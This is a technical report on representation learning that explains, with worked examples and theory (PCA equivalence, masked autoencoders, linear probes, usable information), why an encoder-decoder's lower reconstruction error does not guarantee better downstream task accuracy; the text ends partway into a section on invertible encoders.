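# Why lower reconstruction error does not guarantee better downstream accuracy, and how the gap is measured

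## What reconstruction error measures and what a downstream task needs

An encoder-decoder is a pair of functions, usually neural networks. The encoder turns an input, such as an image or a recording, into a smaller set of numbers or symbols called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code alone. Statisticians long used such methods to compress or plot data. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) describes how the aim has since shifted to training encoders on large unlabelled collections in the hope that the codes will help with some later prediction. This later prediction is called the downstream task, and it may be classification, question answering, forecasting or the generation of new images.

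Developers usually train an encoder and decoder together to reduce reconstruction error, the difference between the original input and the rebuilt one, and often use the same error to choose between rival pairs. Reconstruction error then serves as a proxy metric, a substitute for the score people want that takes less compute or is available sooner. For example, *TsLLM* (Parker, Chan and colleagues, 2025) connects a time-series encoder-decoder to a large language model. The encoder and decoder together have about a million parameters, the language model has seven billion, and training the combined system took roughly 800 GPU-hours. It would be useful to know which encoder to pick before spending that compute.

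An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, is a convenient running example. A standard clinical recording lasts 10 seconds and has 12 leads, which are simultaneous traces of the same heartbeats from different angles. At 100 readings a second, that is 1,000 readings per lead and 12,000 in all. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) presents 21,837 such recordings from 18,885 patients. The diagnostic labels fall into five broad classes: normal, heart attack, conduction disturbance, hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) and changes in the part of the trace that follows each beat's main spike. With these data, one can measure both how well a decoder reconstructs the trace and how well a classifier predicts the diagnosis from the code.

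As plain text, one such recording takes up 84,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or seven per reading. The encoder that Parker and colleagues built splits each lead into runs of 32 readings and turns each run into 12 numbers. The 12,000 readings make about 375 runs, so the encoded recording holds about 4,500 numbers. The language model receives each run as a single token.

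### Measuring the error

Write x for the input, f for the encoder and g for the decoder. Esser and colleagues give the usual training problem, which is to find the f and g that minimise

Σ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖²

over the training examples. Dividing that sum by the number of values gives the mean squared error, or MSE. Suppose a trace had only three readings, 2, 5 and 3, and the decoder returned 2, 4 and 5. The misses are 0, −1 and 2, their squares are 0, 1 and 4, and the MSE is 5/3, about 1.67. The miss of 2 counts four times as much as the miss of 1. A decoder that returned 4, 4 and 3 would get exactly the same 1.67, although its big miss falls on the first reading instead of the last. MSE depends on the size of the misses. It does not depend on where they fall, or on whether a cardiologist would look there.

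Reconstruction error also depends on how the data are scaled. Before encoding, Parker and colleagues subtract each sequence's mean and divide by its standard deviation, since time series range from microvolts to millions of dollars. After that step, a decoder that ignored the code and drew a flat line at the mean would have an MSE of 1, so an MSE of 0.2 means that about a fifth of the variance is lost. But normalising also removes absolute size, which can be diagnostic in an ECG, where high voltage in the main spike is one criterion for hypertrophy. TsLLM therefore encodes the mean and standard deviation separately and adds them back for the language model. The MSE on the normalised trace would be the same without those two values.

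Reconstruction error depends on both the encoder and the decoder. Using a stronger decoder with the same encoder may lower the error without changing the code, so a classifier that takes the code as input would perform the same.

### Four settings that move the error

Enlarging the code cannot raise the best attainable reconstruction error, because the encoder and decoder can leave the extra numbers unused. An encoder can copy the input into a code of the same size, which allows zero error, so designers who want compression keep the code smaller than the input.

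Patch length is the number of consecutive readings that the encoder takes as one unit; for images, it is the number of pixels along a side. With 12 code numbers per patch, a patch length of 32 gives the ECG a code of 4,500 numbers, a length of 16 gives 9,000, and a length of 64 gives 2,250. A shorter patch usually lowers the error, partly because it makes the code bigger, but it also requires more computation. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, compute a score for every pair of units, so the work grows with the square of the sequence length, as *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains. One lead's 1,000 readings would need a million scores if each were its own unit, while its 31 or so patches need about a thousand. Patches may also overlap, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Sample-Level Tokenization Strategies for MEG Foundation Models*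 (2026) notes in its survey of methods for brain recordings, and overlap makes the sequence longer.

Quantisation replaces a continuous value or vector with the nearest entry in a finite list, the codebook. In the simplest version for time series, the designer divides the range of possible values into bins and gives each bin a symbol. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced a learned codebook with a model called VQ-VAE. The encoder produces a vector, a look-up finds the closest entry, and the decoder receives that entry in place of the vector. If the codebook contained (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 0), and the encoder produced (0.8, 0.9), the decoder would receive (1, 1), and the code would be 2, that entry's position in the list. A look-up has no gradient, the signal that shows which way to adjust a network's weights, so VQ-VAE copies the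 gradient at the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output. Separate loss terms pull the codebook entries and the encoder's outputs towards each other.

Quantisation makes it easy to count the code's rate, the number of bits of information it carries about the input. A symbol from a list of 512 carries at most 9 bits. In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues turned a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid of such symbols, which takes about 42.6 times fewer bits than the original. An ECG with one such symbol per 32-reading patch would take at most 3,375 bits. Rounding loses information because the decoder never receives the difference between the vector and its entry in the list. *Phaedra* (2026), which presents a quantised encoder-decoder for data from the physical sciences, splits the total reconstruction error into a part due to the encoder-decoder and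 a part due to the quantiser. With the same network and comparable training, the continuous version should reconstruct the input at least as well as the quantised one.

The last setting, β, comes from the β-VAE. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a noisy code: for each number in it the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve with that mean and spread. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added a single weight to the training objective. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) writes it as a loss to minimise:

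L = −E<sub>q(z|x)</sub>[log p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the input and z is the code. The encoder outputs the distribution q(z|x), and p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original input given the code. The reference distribution p(z) is fixed, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The reconstruction term, the part with the logarithm, is large when the decoder gives the true input a low probability. If the decoder's distribution is a bell curve of fixed width, this term equals the squared error apart from a constant factor and a constant offset, so in practice it becomes MSE. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's distribution for a given input departs from the reference. It is zero when the encoder outputs mean 0 and spread 1 for every input, in which case the code carries no information about the input.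 *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) describes the KL term as a complexity penalty, and *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) shows that it sets an upper bound on the information the code can transmit. β is the weight on this penalty. At β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE. Training favours reconstruction when β is below 1, while a β above 1 reduces the information in the code and tends to raise the reconstruction error. Parker and colleagues maximise the same objective with the signs reversed, and raise β during training from near zero to a peak of 1.5.

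Raw values of β do not compare well across models. Higgins and colleagues recommend multiplying β by the size of the code and dividing by the size of the input. Then β = 4 comes to about 0.01 for a 10-number code and a 4,096-pixel image, but 1.5 for a 12-number code and a 32-reading patch.

### Judging a code on a task

The test that needs the least computation is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen code. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a way to examine neural networks layer by layer. For ECGs, Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a full procedure. They freeze the encoder, run every recording through it and train one logistic regression for each diagnosis. The regression multiplies each number in the code by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. They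 try several settings of the regression, keep the one that does best on a validation set, and report its score on a separate test set. To estimate how much of a difference is due to chance, they resample the test set 1,000 times and give the range that covers 95% of the results. They also run the same procedure on an encoder with random, untrained weights, because a probe's score means little without that baseline.

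A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a code's values can recover the information a task needs. If the probe fails, the code may still contain that information in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

In fine-tuning, the developer unfreezes the encoder and continues training its weights, together with the new classifier, on the labelled examples. Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025) score ECG encoders both ways in *BenchECG and xECG*, and warn that fine-tuning can mask differences between encoders by overwriting what they learned in pretraining. A probe therefore measures the encoder's existing code, while fine-tuning measures how good a starting point the encoder is for further training.

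The test that takes more compute is to train a larger model on top of the code. Parker and colleagues place small adapter layers between the encoder and the language model, to convert each patch's code into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. They first train only the adapter and the layers that encode scale, keeping everything else frozen. Then they unfreeze all parameters and train the system on a mixture of text and time series. One of the final scores is the share of questions about ECGs that the system answers exactly right. Some are yes-or-no questions, some offer a choice between options, and some are open. Because the second stage also changes the encoder, the reconstruction error measured beforehand describes an earlier version of it, which could by itself make that error a less reliable predictor of downstream accuracy.

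### Reading a code and predicting one

A tokenizer is an encoder-decoder whose codes are the units that a second, larger model reads or predicts. Reading and predicting require different properties of the code. When a classifier or a language model reads the code of an ECG to name a diagnosis, the decoder is not used, and the code can safely omit any detail of the trace that is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

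In the other use, a generator (a second model that learns to predict codes) produces a new code and the decoder turns it into a signal. van den Oord and colleagues first train the encoder-decoder, then fit a generator to the codes of the training images, draw new codes from it one position at a time, and decode them. Reconstruction error directly affects the result here, since a decoder that blurs fine detail will blur it in every generated image, however good the generator. But the result also depends on how easy the codes are to predict, which reconstruction error does not measure. Image researchers therefore score the two kinds of image separately, using Fréchet distances called rFID for reconstructed images and gFID for generated ones.

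*AToken* (2025), which proposes one tokenizer for images, video and 3D objects, divides earlier systems into tokenizers for reconstruction and generation, and encoders for understanding. Some systems need to support both uses. For example, TsLLM answers questions about an ECG and also forecasts a series by repeatedly generating the next patch, decoding it and adding it to the input.

### Comparing two orderings

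To find out whether a proxy tracks a task, one scores several models on both and compares the orderings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. Take four invented models:

| Model | Reconstruction error | Rank (lowest error first) | Task accuracy | Rank (highest accuracy first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 58% | 2 |
| B | 0.20 | 2 | 61% | 1 |
| C | 0.30 | 3 | 55% | 3 |
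| D | 0.40 | 4 | 50% | 4 |

With no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Here the differences are −1, 1, 0 and 0, so their squares add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Despite this strong correlation, a developer who chose by reconstruction error alone would pick model A and lose three points of accuracy.

The sign of the rank correlation depends on how the models are ranked. If the lowest error and the lowest accuracy each get rank 1, a perfect proxy gives −1 instead of 1. The correlation also depends on which models are included. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of tokenizers for robot movements, measured the correlation across 849 pairings of a tokenizer with a robot controller on three tasks. It deliberately kept the pairings with high error or low success, because the relationship can look quite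 different without the poor models.

Of two models, the one with the lower reconstruction error need not score higher on the downstream task. Van den Oord and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the usefulness of reconstruction error as a training objective depends on what people will use the features for. The two scores can still be related. In the table above, they disagree on the order of one pair of models but agree on the other five. None of this is a reason to prefer a high error, since a code that was identical for every ECG would have a very high error and be useless for any diagnosis.

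*Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (2026), which studies codes for the firing of nerve cells, states in a heading that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient. This report makes the "not sufficient" claim. "Necessary" seems right for a code that has to serve many purposes, but too strong for a single task. A code consisting of one yes-or-no flag for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, would reconstruct the heart trace very badly but still give a fibrillation classifier everything it needs. The same flag would be nearly useless for detecting an old heart attack, so any claim that one code is better than another should specify the task.

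## Theory: squared error rewards variance, not relevance to the task

Suppose every input consists of two unrelated numbers, a and b. The number a has mean 0 and variance 100 and carries no information about the label. The label is b, which is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the rest. The encoder may send the decoder only one of the two numbers.

Suppose each input is a pair of independent numbers (a, b), where a has mean 0 and variance 100, and b is +1 or −1 with equal probability and determines the class. The encoder can send only one of the two numbers. If it sends a, the decoder returns a exactly and does best to fill in 0 for b, so the squared error is 1 on every input. A classifier that takes this code as input is right 50% of the time. If the encoder sends b, the decoder fills in 0 for a and the squared error averages 100, but the classifier is right every time. Minimizing squared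 error therefore selects a, which has more variance but carries no information about the class.

This outcome depends on the units. Recording b as +11 and −11 would give it a variance of 121, and the code containing the label would then have the lower error, although b would be no more informative than before. The P wave in an ECG, a small bump before each main spike, is a roughly similar case. It is several times lower than the spike, but its absence is one sign of atrial fibrillation. A decoder that replaced the P wave with a flat line would increase the MSE only slightly.

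### Why a linear autoencoder is principal component analysis

The encoder in a linear autoencoder is less restricted than the one in the example, because it can send any weighted sums of the input's values. The decoder also computes only weighted sums. Training the two on squared error amounts to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (Ji, Deng and colleagues, 2021) writes out the equivalence for a code of any length, but the Pythagorean theorem is enough to prove it for a code of one number.

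Let w be a direction of length 1 in the space of inputs. The code is w·x, the position of the input x along that direction, and the decoder returns the point (w·x)w. That point is the foot of the perpendicular from x to the line along w, so

‖x‖² = (w·x)² + ‖x − (w·x)w‖²

When averaged over inputs with mean zero, the left side becomes the total variance of the data, and the right side becomes the variance of the code plus the reconstruction error. No encoder can change the total, so lowering the error is the same as raising the variance of the code. In the example the total is 101, and a code that mixes a and b at an angle θ has variance 100cos²θ + sin²θ. This is largest at θ = 0, so the linear autoencoder encodes only a, even when every mixture is available.

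A code of k numbers minimises squared error by capturing the k directions of largest variance. These are the leading eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, which is computed without the labels. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) recounts Baldi and Hornik's classic result that the training loss has no inferior local minima. The solution is unique except that the encoder may mix the k numbers in any reversible linear way, as long as the decoder undoes the mixing. A linear probe can undo it too, so neither better optimisation nor a different starting point will produce a more useful code.

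The equivalence holds for any data, but only with squared error and a linear encoder and decoder. Nonlinearity alone does not necessarily solve the problem. Esser and colleagues give a small example in which points come from two intersecting discs in three dimensions, one disc per class. Kernel PCA, which applies PCA after a fixed nonlinear transformation, compressed each point to two numbers that were uninformative about its class, and raising the number of unlabelled points from 10 to 1,000 did not help. VICReg, which trains an encoder to give two altered copies of an input similar codes, almost separated the classes.

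### How closely the labels follow the variance

In real data the label usually depends on many directions, some of which have large variance. To find out how far reconstruction and classification conflict, Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, put both into one loss. Leaving out some transposes, it is

L(V, W, Z) = ‖WVX − Y‖² + λ‖ZVX − X‖²

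Each column of X is an input, and the matching column of Y marks its class with a 1. The encoder V turns each input into K numbers. The classifier W predicts the label from these numbers, and the decoder Z reconstructs the input from them. The weight λ sets how much reconstruction counts.

If the encoder can give any training input any code, the codes that minimize this loss lie along the top K eigenvectors of YᵀY + λXᵀX. YᵀY and XᵀX each have a row and a column for every training input. An entry of XᵀX is the dot product of two inputs, which measures how similar their raw values are. An entry of YᵀY is 1 if two inputs share a class and 0 otherwise. The codes therefore reflect both kinds of similarity. As λ goes to 0, the solution becomes ordinary least-squares regression on the labels, and as λ grows without limit, it becomes PCA.

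In the two-number example with b as the target, sending a adds 1 per input to the label term and λ to the reconstruction term. Sending b adds nothing to the label term and 100λ to the reconstruction term. The best code therefore switches from b to a when λ rises above 1/99.

Balestriero and LeCun call the two tasks perfectly aligned when the solution does not depend on λ. They prove that this happens exactly when the top K eigenvectors of XᵀX and those of YᵀY span the same K-dimensional space. In the example with K = 1, one table gives a and the other gives b, so the condition fails completely. In practice, Balestriero and LeCun report, it never holds, and they define a graded measure instead:

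alignment(k) = Σ<sub>i≤k</sub> ‖YᵀY vᵢ‖² / Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖YᵀY vᵢ‖²

Here vᵢ is the i-th eigenvector of XᵀX, in order of decreasing variance. Its entries are the training inputs' values on the i-th principal component, scaled so that vᵢ has length 1. Multiplying by YᵀY adds up these values within each class, so a component contributes a lot if inputs of the same class have similar values and nothing if the values cancel out within every class. When the classes are equally large, alignment(k) is the reduction in squared error that a linear classifier can achieve with the first k components, divided by the reduction it can achieve with all of them. In the example, alignment(1) is 0 and alignment(2) is 1.

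The alignment curves differed greatly across seven image datasets. For images without a background, such as handwritten digits, the tasks aligned well even when the code was only 20% as long as the input. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes, and alignment was worse with 100 classes, especially for short codes. On TinyImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, alignment rose linearly with code length and reached 1 only when the code was as long as the input. This linear rise means that, on average, a high-variance component helped the classifier no more than a low-variance one, so the order in which PCA keeps components is close to irrelevant to the task on that dataset.

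The measure describes a linear classifier's error on its training data, and a deep classifier may do better with the same components. Balestriero and LeCun extend the analysis to any sufficiently powerful nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder. For nonlinear decoders, the equivalence holds only at the start of training. They also argue that the order of the components matters during training, because gradient descent fits the large components first and the variance of natural images falls exponentially from one component to the next. Their experiments on images stripped of high-variance or low-variance components, described in a later section, support the linear analysis.

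This problem is less severe when the code is long. A long enough code can keep both the high-variance components and the ones the classifier needs, though the information needed for classification can still be hard to extract from a code that keeps everything.

### A direction that the covariance does not show

In the examples so far, the informative direction has too little variance to be worth keeping. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) construct data in which the informative direction has exactly the same variance as noise. They call this the spiked cumulant model.

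Each input starts as Gaussian noise in d dimensions, where d is large, with variance 1 in every direction. The construction picks two random directions, u and v. For each input, it draws two hidden numbers, s and t, and adds su + tv to the noise. It then shrinks the data along v until the variance there is 1 again.

The numbers s and t are dependent but uncorrelated. In the main example, s follows a standard normal distribution, and t is +√2 if s is further than about 0.67 from zero and −√2 otherwise. So s determines t, but the correlation is zero because the sign of s makes no difference. Adding t times v raises the variance along v from 1 to 3, and multiplying the component along v by 1/√3 brings it back to 1. The covariance matrix then has a variance of 2 along u and 1 in every direction perpendicular to u, so it can't be used to identify v.

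The autoencoder has one hidden unit. It computes w·x, applies a fixed function σ and multiplies the result by the same w. If σ leaves its input unchanged, the autoencoder is linear, and by the PCA argument w ends up along u, given enough inputs. For any σ, the output lies on the line along w. The closest point to x on that line is the perpendicular projection of x, which a linear autoencoder returns when w has unit length. A nonlinear σ therefore can't achieve a lower error than the best linear version.

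For the downstream task, Conde Mendes and colleagues labeled each input x by the sign of its component along v and predicted the label from the sign of w·x. The linear autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both training and test data but classified at chance. Versions with ReLU and ELU activations had higher reconstruction errors but classified much better than chance once there were enough inputs. Simulations with 2,000-dimensional inputs matched the theoretical curves.

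A nonlinear autoencoder can learn v even though it too trains on squared error, because its loss depends differently on the overlaps of w with u and v. For a linear autoencoder, the loss contains only the squares of these overlaps, and v drops out because its variance is the same as the noise. A nonlinear σ can add a term proportional to the squared overlap with u times the overlap with v. Its coefficient contains the average of s²t, which is positive here because t is positive when s is large. At a random start, both overlaps are only about 1/√d. The squared term makes the overlap with u grow exponentially, and once it is large enough, the mixed term moves w towards v as well. Both overlaps reach a substantial size after a time proportional to log d.

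The activation function has to suit the data. Because tanh is antisymmetric, the mixed term vanishes, and tanh fails to find v in this example. In a variant where the lowest-order dependence between the hidden numbers is through s³t, tanh succeeds and ReLU fails.

Even among nonlinear autoencoders, which practitioners might be more likely to compare by error alone, lower error did not always mean better accuracy. ReLU had a higher test error than ELU but, with enough inputs, better accuracy, so choosing the activation function by validation loss would have picked the less accurate one.

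The result depends on which direction carries the label. Every nonlinear version Conde Mendes and colleagues tried needed more inputs than the linear one to find u. If the label had been the sign of s, the linear autoencoder would probably have had both the lower error and, on small datasets, the better accuracy. The guarantee that the linear autoencoder has the lowest error also holds only for decoders whose outputs lie on a straight line. A deep decoder, which the model leaves out, can follow a curve and reach a lower error than PCA. The proof about training assumes unlimited data and a w of fixed length. The predictions for finite data come from the replica method of statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous here.

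### Rebuilding an input from a damaged copy

Many encoders in use today were trained on a modified form of reconstruction. A denoising autoencoder gets a damaged copy of the input and has to return the original. In a masked autoencoder (MAE), the damage is hiding part of the input, usually whole patches. The hope is that filling in what is missing requires more useful features than copying does, but whether it works depends on how the input is damaged.

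Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every coordinate cannot help a linear autoencoder. With noise of variance τ, the best encoder ranks each principal direction by q²/(q + τ), where q is the data's variance along that direction, and keeps the highest k. This quantity increases with q for every τ, so the encoder keeps the same directions as PCA. In the two-number example with τ = 50, a scores about 67 and b about 0.02. For any labels, the classifier trained on top is also the same function of the input as it would be without noise. Bisulco and colleagues note that noise of this kind is equivalent to a penalty on large weights. The proof does not cover nonlinear networks, or noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

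Uneven noise can help a great deal. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models of data with some useful and some irrelevant components. If the added noise falls on the irrelevant components and is strong enough, reconstruction drops them and gives the same encoder as training on clean data. In the two-number example, however, the paper's formula implies that the encoder switches to b only when the noise added to a has a variance above 9,900, which is 99 times the variance of a itself. More data does not lower this threshold much, since it remains even with infinitely many inputs. A supervised model, by contrast, learns to ignore a from enough labelled examples without any added noise.

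Van Assel and colleagues compare this with joint embedding, which has no decoder and trains the encoder to give two damaged copies of the same input similar codes. In the example, joint embedding drops a as soon as the noise on a is greater than zero. Reconstruction has the advantage when irrelevant components are weak. If a had a variance of 0.25, plain reconstruction would keep b with no added noise. They recommend reconstruction when irrelevant components are weak and little is known about which damage to apply, and joint embedding when irrelevant components are strong. In 2021, Ji and colleagues had proved a related result for a linear form of contrastive learning, which also pushes the codes of different inputs apart. It recovered the signal better than an autoencoder when the noise was uneven.

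Van Assel and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in deep networks. They corrupted photographs with pixelation, noise and blur, and trained linear probes on three kinds of encoder. Going from the mildest to the most severe corruption reduced accuracy by an average of 25% for an MAE, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding methods. The three encoders differ in more than their training objective, so the comparison only suggests that the objective caused the gap.

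### What masking selects

Masking can be used without knowing which components are irrelevant to the task. Balestriero and LeCun derive the best linear encoder for any kind of input corruption, and computing their alignment measure with that encoder shows when masking helps. On CIFAR-100, where alignment was initially poor, masking improved it, especially for short codes. On a dataset of handwritten Arabic digits, where alignment was already good, masking reduced it unless the masked patches were single pixels. The best patch size varied by dataset.

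Bisulco and colleagues explain what masking favours. They hide each patch with probability m and take the error over the whole input, so that, with encoder A and decoder B, the average loss for a linear MAE becomes

‖X − (1 − m)XAB‖² + m(1 − m)‖GAB‖²

(Each input is a row of X here, not a column.) The first term resembles ordinary reconstruction. The second is a penalty that discourages the network from rebuilding a patch from its own values. Here GᵀG is XᵀX with every entry set to zero except those for pairs of coordinates in the same patch. At m = 0 the penalty vanishes and the solution is PCA. The solution is also PCA if coordinates correlate only with others in their own patch, because then the visible patches don't help predict a hidden one.

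The two-number example falls into that last category. If a and b are separate patches, neither helps predict the other, so masking changes nothing. It has an effect only when patches share information. Suppose b is copied into several coordinates, each its own patch, alongside a single a with variance 100. With plain reconstruction, the encoder sends b only when there are more than 100 copies of it. Under the formula of Bisulco and colleagues with m = 0.8, 24 copies are enough. But if all 24 copies are in one patch, masking gives b no advantage and the encoder sends a.

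Patch size and masking ratio therefore determine which correlations an MAE learns. Bisulco and colleagues trained linear models on a chain of 32 values in which neighbours are strongly correlated, with patches of eight values. The plain autoencoder learned waves of different frequencies, as PCA does on natural images. The MAE put most weight on the values at the edges of patches, which best predict the neighbouring patches. On CIFAR-10, raising either the masking ratio or the patch size made the model use more distant pixels.

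Whether that helps depends on the task. When the task was to predict the output of an image filter, all masking ratios did about equally well for small filters, and high ratios did better for large ones. With short codes, MAEs also beat a plain autoencoder at estimating depth in street scenes. The analysis covers only pairwise correlations, so it would miss a direction like v in the spiked cumulant model. Bisulco and colleagues also say it offers limited insight into transformer design.

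Practical MAEs usually take the error over the hidden patches only, and this makes masking more powerful. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, analyse that loss for a one-unit linear autoencoder that hides single coordinates. For a direction r and a covariance matrix Σ, they compare the part of each loss that favours r:

- plain reconstruction: rᵀΣr
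- masked reconstruction: m(1 − m) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

Subtracting the diagonal removes each coordinate's own variance and leaves only its correlations with other coordinates. In the example, a now contributes nothing, and two copies of b are enough for the encoder to represent b instead of a, however large a's variance is.

They prove this for data with one shared signal spread thinly over all d coordinates, plus independent noise that is stronger in some coordinates than in others. The masked autoencoder finds the signal if the number of inputs is a large enough multiple of d, but PCA does not find it at any fixed multiple, because the noisiest coordinates dominate the variance. The theorem assumes Gaussian signals, a loss averaged over all possible masks, and noise variances that either have no upper limit or satisfy extra conditions on their distribution. If the noise is equally strong everywhere,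 masking has no advantage in this model, and the two methods are predicted to need the same number of inputs. Some versions of PCA also correct for uneven noise, although masking did better than two of them in the simulations.

The number of different masks matters as well. For weak signals, Medina Moreira and colleagues calculate that the number of inputs needed to find the signal is proportional to

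1 + (1/K)(1/(2m(1 − m)) − 1)

where K is the number of masks that each input gets during training. With half the coordinates hidden, a single fixed mask per input doubles the requirement compared with fresh masks every time, and ten masks raise it by 10%. This comes from a replica calculation, not a proof. A small language model followed the same order: its average score on eight language tasks was 62.7 with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with fresh masks.

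PCA has the lowest squared error on intact data of any linear autoencoder with the same code length. So if masking leads a linear encoder to different directions, its error on intact data can only stay the same or rise, even if the code becomes far more useful. Ranking plain and masked autoencoders by how well they rebuild the full input would tend to favour the plain ones. Medina Moreira and colleagues also found that training their plain autoencoders for photographs longer could keep lowering the MSE while the linear probe got worse.

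Masked prediction can also have lower reconstruction error than PCA, depending on the setup and the data. *A Random Matrix Theory of Masked Self-Supervised Regression* (Wortsman, Gerace and colleagues, 2026) compares PCA with a linear regression that predicts each coordinate from all the others, with no short code in between. When the data consist of even noise plus a few strong shared directions, PCA always has the lower error. In a series where each value depends on the one before it, masked prediction can do better unless PCA keeps nearly as many components as there are readings. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, for instance, a reading's two neighbours predict about 90% of its variance. PCA needs components for every frequency in the series to match that.

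## Theory: a faithful code can still be hard to use

The codes in the previous section lost the label because keeping other information reduced squared error more. A code that allows exact reconstruction loses nothing, so a classifier that can compute any function can do as well with the code as with the original data. A linear probe, or a network trained on only a few labelled examples, may do worse with the code.

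Take the two-number inputs again, and this time let the encoder send two numbers. Suppose a follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 100, and b is the label, +1 or −1. If the encoder copies a and b, the decoder returns both exactly, and a linear classifier that looks only at b is right every time. Now suppose the encoder sends a and c, where c is b times the sign of a. The decoder multiplies c by the sign of a and gets b back. The reconstruction error is still zero and the code is no longer than before, but the label now depends on both numbers together:

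| a | c | Label b | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | +1 | +1 | 25% |
| positive | −1 | −1 | 25% |
| negative | +1 | −1 | 25% |
| negative | −1 | +1 | 25% |

No linear rule on this code exceeds 75% accuracy. If a is plotted from left to right, with the c = +1 inputs in an upper row and the c = −1 inputs in a lower row, the +1 labels are on the right in the upper row and on the left in the lower row. A linear rule with a positive weight on a cuts each row at one point and predicts +1 to the right of the cut. It can get the whole upper row right by cutting at zero, but it can get at most half of the lower row right, by putting the cut beyond all the data so that every input there gets the same label. A negative weight on a swaps the roles of the two rows, and a rule that ignores a gets 50%.

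The usual linear probe, logistic regression, would do even worse. The label is uncorrelated with a and with c, so the logistic regression with the lowest loss gives both a weight of zero and has an accuracy of 50%. If the probe also received the product of a and c, it would be right every time, because the sign of that product is b. A small neural network could learn this rule from a and c, given enough examples.

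### Total information and usable information

Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that for any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

So no encoder can add information about the label. If a decoder can recover the input exactly, the inequality applies to the decoder too, so the code and the input carry the same amount of information about the label. Both codes in the example carry exactly 1 bit about the label, the maximum for a yes-or-no label whose two values are equally likely. Mutual information can't distinguish the codes because it measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from them.

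Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that ideal reader with a restricted one. Let V be the set of predictors the reader is allowed to use, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor f takes X and gives a probability to every possible Y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach:

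H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) = min<sub>f in V</sub> E[−log f[X](Y)]

Usable information is the reduction in this loss compared with the best prediction that ignores X:

I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

In the example, the best prediction without a code is 50:50, with a loss of 1 bit. Logistic regression on the code (a, b) can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so that code has 1 bit of usable information for logistic regression. On (a, c), its best prediction is still 50:50, so that code has none. If V contained small neural networks, both codes would have 1 bit.

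When the predictor family V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. When V contains only linear regressions with a fixed error variance, usable information equals R², the share of variance explained, times the total variance of the target. A linear probe therefore measures only the information that linear predictors can use.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. Someone with the public key and unlimited computation could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so the two have the same mutual information with any label. A language model could predict the label from the plain text but would get almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore increases usable information, whereas by the data-processing inequality no processing can increase mutual information. A good encoder does something similar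 when it turns pixels into features that a linear classifier can use. *A Pitfall of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (Alberti, Seuret and colleagues, 2017) describes the opposite case, in which an encoder copies its input. Its reconstruction error is zero, but a classifier gains nothing from using its code instead of the raw data.

The definition assumes that the reader finds the best predictor in V, but a real reader has to find it from a limited number of labelled examples. Xu and colleagues bound the difference between the usable information estimated from N examples and the true value. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it is at most

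4ℛ + 2B√(2 log(1/δ) / N)

Here B limits the size of the log-probabilities, and ℛ (the Rademacher complexity) measures how easily predictors in V can fit random noise. ℛ typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many examples halve the bound. ℛ is larger for more flexible families of predictors. A flexible predictor may be able to use a code that a linear predictor can't, but it may need many more labels to do so. A code that a simple predictor can use therefore has an advantage when labels are scarce.

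### Invertible encoders on real images

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested this on handwritten digits in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, using the top half of each image (392 pixels) as input. A linear classifier on those raw pixels reached about 85% accuracy, and small neural networks trained with labels reached about 94%, so the pixels contained information that the linear classifier could not use.

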